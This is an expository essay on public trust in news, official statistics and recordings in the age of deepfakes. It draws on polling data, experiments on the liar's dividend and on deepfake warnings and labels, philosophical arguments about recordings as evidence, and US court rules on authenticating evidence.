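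Another large poll that month found nearly twice as much trust. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of 5,193 adults had at least some trust in information from national news organisations, and 75 per cent in information from local ones. The national figure was 76 per cent in 2016, 67 per cent in March 2025 and 56 per cent that September, so the latest rise reversed only about half of the fall between March and September.

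Most of the gap between the two polls probably comes from their questions. Gallup asks about reporting the news "fully, accurately and fairly", as quoted in Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low*. Pew asks only about the information, and counts people with "some" trust as trusting. Someone who thinks newspapers get their facts right but choose their stories unfairly could count as trusting in Pew's poll and distrustful in Gallup's. The Reuters Institute at Oxford asked a different question for its *Digital News Report 2025*, which was whether people in 48 markets could trust most news most of the time, and 40 per cent agreed.

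### Trust in official bodies and their figures

The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that, across 33 member countries, 40 per cent of people have high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43 per cent have little or none. People tend to trust courts, the police and the civil service much more. Trust in government fell between 2021 and 2023 and has changed little on average since, according to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026).

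Americans' answers in polls depend heavily on which part of the government the pollster mentions. The table draws on Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government* (2025), AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), SSRS's *A discussion of American public opinion about the U.S. federal statistical system* and the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* (2026). AP-NORC is a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago.

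| Poll | What people judged | Answers counted as trust | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | The government in Washington, to do what is right | Just about always, or most of the time | 22% (2024) | 17% (September 2025) |
| AP-NORC | Information about the government from federal agencies | A great deal, or quite a bit | 18% (2024) | 11% (August 2026) |
| AP-NORC | Federal information about jobs and unemployment | A great deal, or quite a bit | 25% (2024) | 15% (August 2026) |
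| SSRS | Federal statistics | Trust | 53% (June 2025) | 47% (March 2026) |
| American Statistical Association | Federal statistics | Tend to trust | 55% (June 2025) | 51% (September 2026) |

Americans may trust the statistics much more than the government that produces them, but the survey wording also accounts for some of the difference. The questionnaire in NORC's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2026), which NORC used for the Association's survey, begins with examples of statistics, such as census counts, crime rates and inflation. It is also easier to say that you "tend to trust" something than that you trust it a great deal. The 4-point fall in the Association's results is within sampling error.

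Public trust in government data seems to respond more to changes in who governs than to changes in the data. Between 2024 and 2026, a period that included a presidential election, the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies fell from 72 to 41 per cent. Among Republicans it rose from 26 to 49 per cent, though almost none of the increase was in strong trust. Readers might treat the ministry's library the same way, and half of those who believed its 2021 file could stop believing it after an election, even though none of its answers had changed.

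Trust looks far higher in Britain. Markson (2024), in *Public confidence in ONS remains high as trust in civil service dips*, reports that 87 per cent of people trusted the Office for National Statistics in 2023, down from 89 per cent in 2021. The survey's analysts left out people who gave no opinion, as the UK Statistics Authority's *Public confidence in official statistics* explains, so the share of the whole public who trusted the office was lower. Trust was 99 per cent among people who had used official statistics and 82 per cent among those who had not. Using the statistics may build trust, or people who already distrust them may avoid using them.

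Some doubt about official figures is reasonable. The American Statistical Association found that response rates to US household surveys fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year from 2000 to 2013 and by 2.5 points a year over the following decade. Proving that a file is authentic would not answer a reader who doubts a recent statistic for this reason, because the reader is questioning whether the statistic is reliable.

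### Belief that a recording is genuine

Pollsters have rarely measured whether people believe a given recording or document is genuine. The closest regular question comes from AP-NORC, which asks how likely people are to consider information factual if they have seen a photograph or video of it. In 2026, 29 per cent said extremely or very likely, 44 per cent moderately likely, and 26 per cent not too likely or not at all likely.

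The first figure was 33 per cent two years earlier, in AP-NORC/USAFacts' *State of the facts 2024* (2024). With about 1,000 respondents in each poll, the difference has a margin of error of 5.8 points, so the 4-point fall could be chance. Over the same period, the share who would accept information because federal agencies had verified it fell from 29 to 19 per cent, which is hard to attribute to chance. Americans seem to have lost more confidence in official verification than in what they can see for themselves.

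The question is still a poor measure of whether people believe a record is authentic. Someone can accept that a video is genuine but doubt that it supports the claim, as with a photograph taken from an angle that makes 30 people look like a crowd. Someone can also be wary of video in general but believe nearly every clip they watch. None of these polls asked about old documents or survey files.

Researchers could measure this better by showing people a mixture of genuine and fake items and recording how many of each kind they accept. Suppose that people accept 80 per cent of the genuine items and 30 per cent of the fakes in 2027, and 65 and 15 per cent in 2031. They have become more suspicious of both kinds, but the gap is still 50 points, so they are no better at telling them apart.

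Many studies have tested whether people can tell true news headlines from false ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles with a total of 194,438 participants. People generally rated true news as more accurate than false news, but they recognised false items as false more readily than they accepted true ones as true. People do much worse with deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers and found that people were right about 55.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. The fakes in those papers came from older generators than today's.

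### The liar's dividend

In September 2025 reporters asked President Trump about an online video of someone throwing a bag out of an upstairs window at the White House. His press office had already told journalists the video showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump said AI had probably generated it, and that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. They argued that this advantage grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because a denial is plausible only to people who know that convincing fakes exist. Teaching people to spot fakes could therefore make false denials more believable.

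A false denial can protect a politician just by making people less sure that the evidence is genuine. Suppose a voter is 95 per cent sure that a damaging video is genuine, and would abandon the politician only if at least 80 per cent sure. A denial that lowers the voter's confidence to 75 per cent would keep the vote, even though the voter still thinks the video is probably real.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested such denials in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal involving a politician. The researchers made up responses from the politician and randomly assigned which one each participant saw. Some responses suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more, to play on uncertainty. Others blamed the story on the politician's opponents, to rally supporters. For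 comparison, some participants saw an apology or no response.

Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician across party lines after a written report, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. They largely failed against video. The denials did not lower people's general trust in the media, so a politician could persuade voters to disbelieve a true story without any change appearing in Gallup's or Pew's figures on media trust.

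The result for video may not last, because the experiments predate the wide use of convincing video generators. The public has since watched many generated clips and may now be more willing to accept a claim that a real video is fake. The result for text is more worrying for archives. A survey file consists of words and numbers, so if the finding carries over, a minister who dislikes the 2021 figures may benefit from calling them fake.

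### Warnings and their side effects

An early experiment suggested that confusion might be a bigger problem than deception. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known fake video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some versions ended before revealing that an actor had supplied the voice. More people were unsure than were fooled, and those who were unsure had less trust in news on social media.

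Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested warnings about deepfakes in two survey experiments for *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. The warnings did not make people better at spotting manipulated political videos, but did make them more likely to think real ones were fake.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three lowered belief in false statements but also in true ones.

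Whether such a warning does more good than harm depends on how common fakes are. Suppose people see 1,000 videos, of which 50 are fake, and a warning makes them 10 percentage points less likely to believe any video. They will believe 5 fewer fakes and reject 95 more genuine videos. If half the videos were fake, the two effects would be equal. This calculation weighs both mistakes equally, though believing a forged declaration of war would be much worse than doubting a genuine holiday video.

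Lower trust can also lead people to rely more on careful sources. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports on an experiment by the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. These readers' trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet their daily visits to its content rose by 2.5 per cent immediately afterwards, and five months later the newspaper had kept slightly more of them as subscribers. The readers had already chosen this newspaper, so the result may not apply to people without a source they consider careful.

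### Whether labels help

A label on a particular picture could avoid the side effects of a general warning, if people understand the label. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with information, similar to Content Credentials, about where the pictures and videos came from and how they had been edited. The information often helped people doubt deceptive posts, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images.

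However, some participants disbelieved honest posts when the provenance information was incomplete or invalid. They tended to confuse whether the provenance information was sound with whether the post was true. The same confusion could lead people to disbelieve the honest photographers who lost their proof when Nikon revoked its certificates.

Labels that say "AI-generated" can also make people doubt true material. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a model had written them. Its effect was a third as large as that of the label "false". Participants assumed that AI wrote the labelled headlines without human supervision, so a more precise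 label might have a smaller effect.

People also draw conclusions from the absence of a label. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. People rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than they did when no headline had a warning.

The same reasoning could lead readers to distrust genuine pictures without credentials, a danger Young and colleagues raised. This is still an inference from studies of warnings. An experiment could test it by showing two groups the same unsigned photographs, but mixing in signed pictures for only one group.

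### The philosophical dispute over recordings

Philosophers disagree about how much a society loses if recordings become easy to fake. Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings support what people tell one another in two ways. They can settle a dispute, as when a tape shows what a minister said at a meeting. They also discourage lying and carelessness, because a witness who knows a tape may exist has a reason to describe the meeting accurately.

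The second effect extends to events that nobody recorded. If everybody knew that a minister could dismiss any tape as a fake, witnesses would have less reason to be careful in describing even untaped meetings. Rini therefore thinks that deepfakes threaten testimony in general, which people rely on for most of what they know.

Don Fallis's argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021) draws on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's view that a signal carries information about an event if it changes the event's probability. One way to measure the amount of information, in bits, is log₂(*after*/*before*), where *before* and *after* are the event's probabilities without and with the signal.

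Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a minister promised to close a reactor. If the minister did, there is a 50 per cent chance that a video of the promise will reach the public. If not, there is a 1 per cent chance that a convincing fake will appear. Someone who sees a video should be 98 per cent sure that the minister made the promise, and the video carries 0.97 bits of information. If the chance of a fake rises to 25 per cent, the viewer should be only 67 per cent sure, and the video carries 0.42 bits.

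On this account, a genuine video becomes less informative once fakes of other events are common, even if nobody is fooled. A viewer who sensibly trusts no video avoids being misled but also fails to learn what the genuine ones show.

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), Joshua Habgood-Coote rejects the alarm about deepfakes. People have faked photographs since the nineteenth century, and he argues that the camera alone never made pictures trustworthy. Photographers, editors and scientists developed rules for making and altering images, and punished colleagues who broke them. He sees deepfakes as another problem for those social practices to deal with, and argues that treating them as a technological catastrophe distracts from harms such as fake pornography of real women.

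Fallis's arithmetic is compatible with this reply, because the relevant chance of a fake is the chance for the particular source. A picture from an agency that checks its photographers can still carry nearly a full bit of information when a picture from an unknown account carries little. People still dispute whether the practices can keep up. Forging a photograph in a darkroom took skill and hours of work, which limited how many fakes editors had to examine. A model can now produce one in seconds, while a careful check still takes a person some time.

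Habgood-Coote's argument seems stronger for archived records, where custody, hashes and separate copies serve much of the purpose he describes. Rini's worry is stronger for a video that a bystander posts from a phone, because no institution vouches for it, and such videos are often the only evidence against powerful people.

### Disputed recordings in court

Courts had to decide whether evidence was genuine long before deepfakes existed. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. This is a low bar, because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. The jury then decides whether it is genuine.

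| Rule | What the party can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(1) | A witness who knows the item | The photographer testifies that the protest picture is theirs |
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence that a process gives accurate results | An engineer explains how a security camera stores its video |
| 901(b)(8) | An item at least 20 years old, found where it should be and with nothing suspicious about it | The library produces the 2021 survey in 2041 |
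| 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that a digital copy matches, usually by its hash | An expert certifies a copy of the survey file |
| 1003 | A duplicate, unless there is a genuine question about the original | The newspaper offers a copy of its signed picture |

A record that passes these tests may still be inadmissible as proof of what it states. A separate rule lets courts accept statements in old documents as evidence that they are true, but since 2017 it has covered only documents from before 1998. The committee that drafts the rules feared that courts would otherwise receive large numbers of unreliable old electronic files. A lawyer who wanted to use the 2021 survey as proof of public opinion would need another way to get it admitted, such as calling an expert who could explain how the firm conducted it.

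Judges have not been impressed by lawyers who merely suggest that evidence might be fake. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers said in 2023 that they could not confirm recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance system, because famous people like him are targets for deepfakes. The California judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. Lawyers for two people on trial over the 2021 attack on the US Capitol suggested that AI might have created or altered video of their clients, but the courts convicted both.

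In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the judge concluded in September 2025 that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness, and dismissed their case.

One of two changes the federal rules committee has considered is a draft Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes, which it kept in reserve instead of publishing for comment. Under the draft, a party that calls an item an AI fabrication must first present enough evidence to support that finding. If it does, the other side must show that the item is more likely than not authentic. A party that offered only a denial therefore could not force its opponent into an expensive inquiry.

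The committee published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. It covers output that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as an AI system's estimate of a car's speed, so it would do little about fakes passed off as authentic. On the committee's usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027. Louisiana has its own law, in force since August 2025, which requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify their evidence.

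A judge can keep a fake from the jury altogether, which matters because telling jurors to ignore a fake after they have watched it may not be enough. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people fake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. The videos influenced even some viewers who had read and believed a warning.

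### What the public can do instead

A court can order the photographer to appear, examine the original camera and punish a witness who lies, and it has months to decide. Someone who sees the protest picture on a phone has none of these powers and may have perhaps ten seconds to judge it. When AP-NORC asked Americans where they would first check a news story about the midterm elections, 37 per cent chose an internet search, 4 per cent a chatbot and 3 per cent a federal agency. AP-NORC also found that only 20 per cent said it was easy to verify AI-generated information.

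People outside a courtroom can still look for other recordings of the same event. In August 2024 Trump, then a candidate, wrote that his opponent Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in a picture from an airport near Detroit. Several news agencies had photographed the crowd, and many people in it had filmed the event. Anyone could compare the pictures without trusting the Harris campaign, much as the official can compare copies of the survey from holders with opposing interests. A bystander's video of a police officer on an otherwise empty street has no other recordings to compare it with.

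The public depends on others to check most records. The ministry's library could make its checks easier to trust by following the order of proof in the draft Rule 901(c). Anyone could challenge the 2021 file, but they would have to give a specific reason, such as a hash that does not match or a software version that did not exist in 2021. A minister's claim that the file is fake would not be enough on its own. The library would then have to publish its answer, and one of the other holders, perhaps the environmental group, would repeat the check.

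This would not persuade someone who distrusts every holder, but many people seem to care how a claim was produced. In AP-NORC's poll, 71 per cent said an explanation of how information was gathered is extremely or very important when they judge whether it is factual. The library should therefore publish the hash with a plain account of how the firm found and questioned people in 2021, since few readers will calculate the hash themselves.
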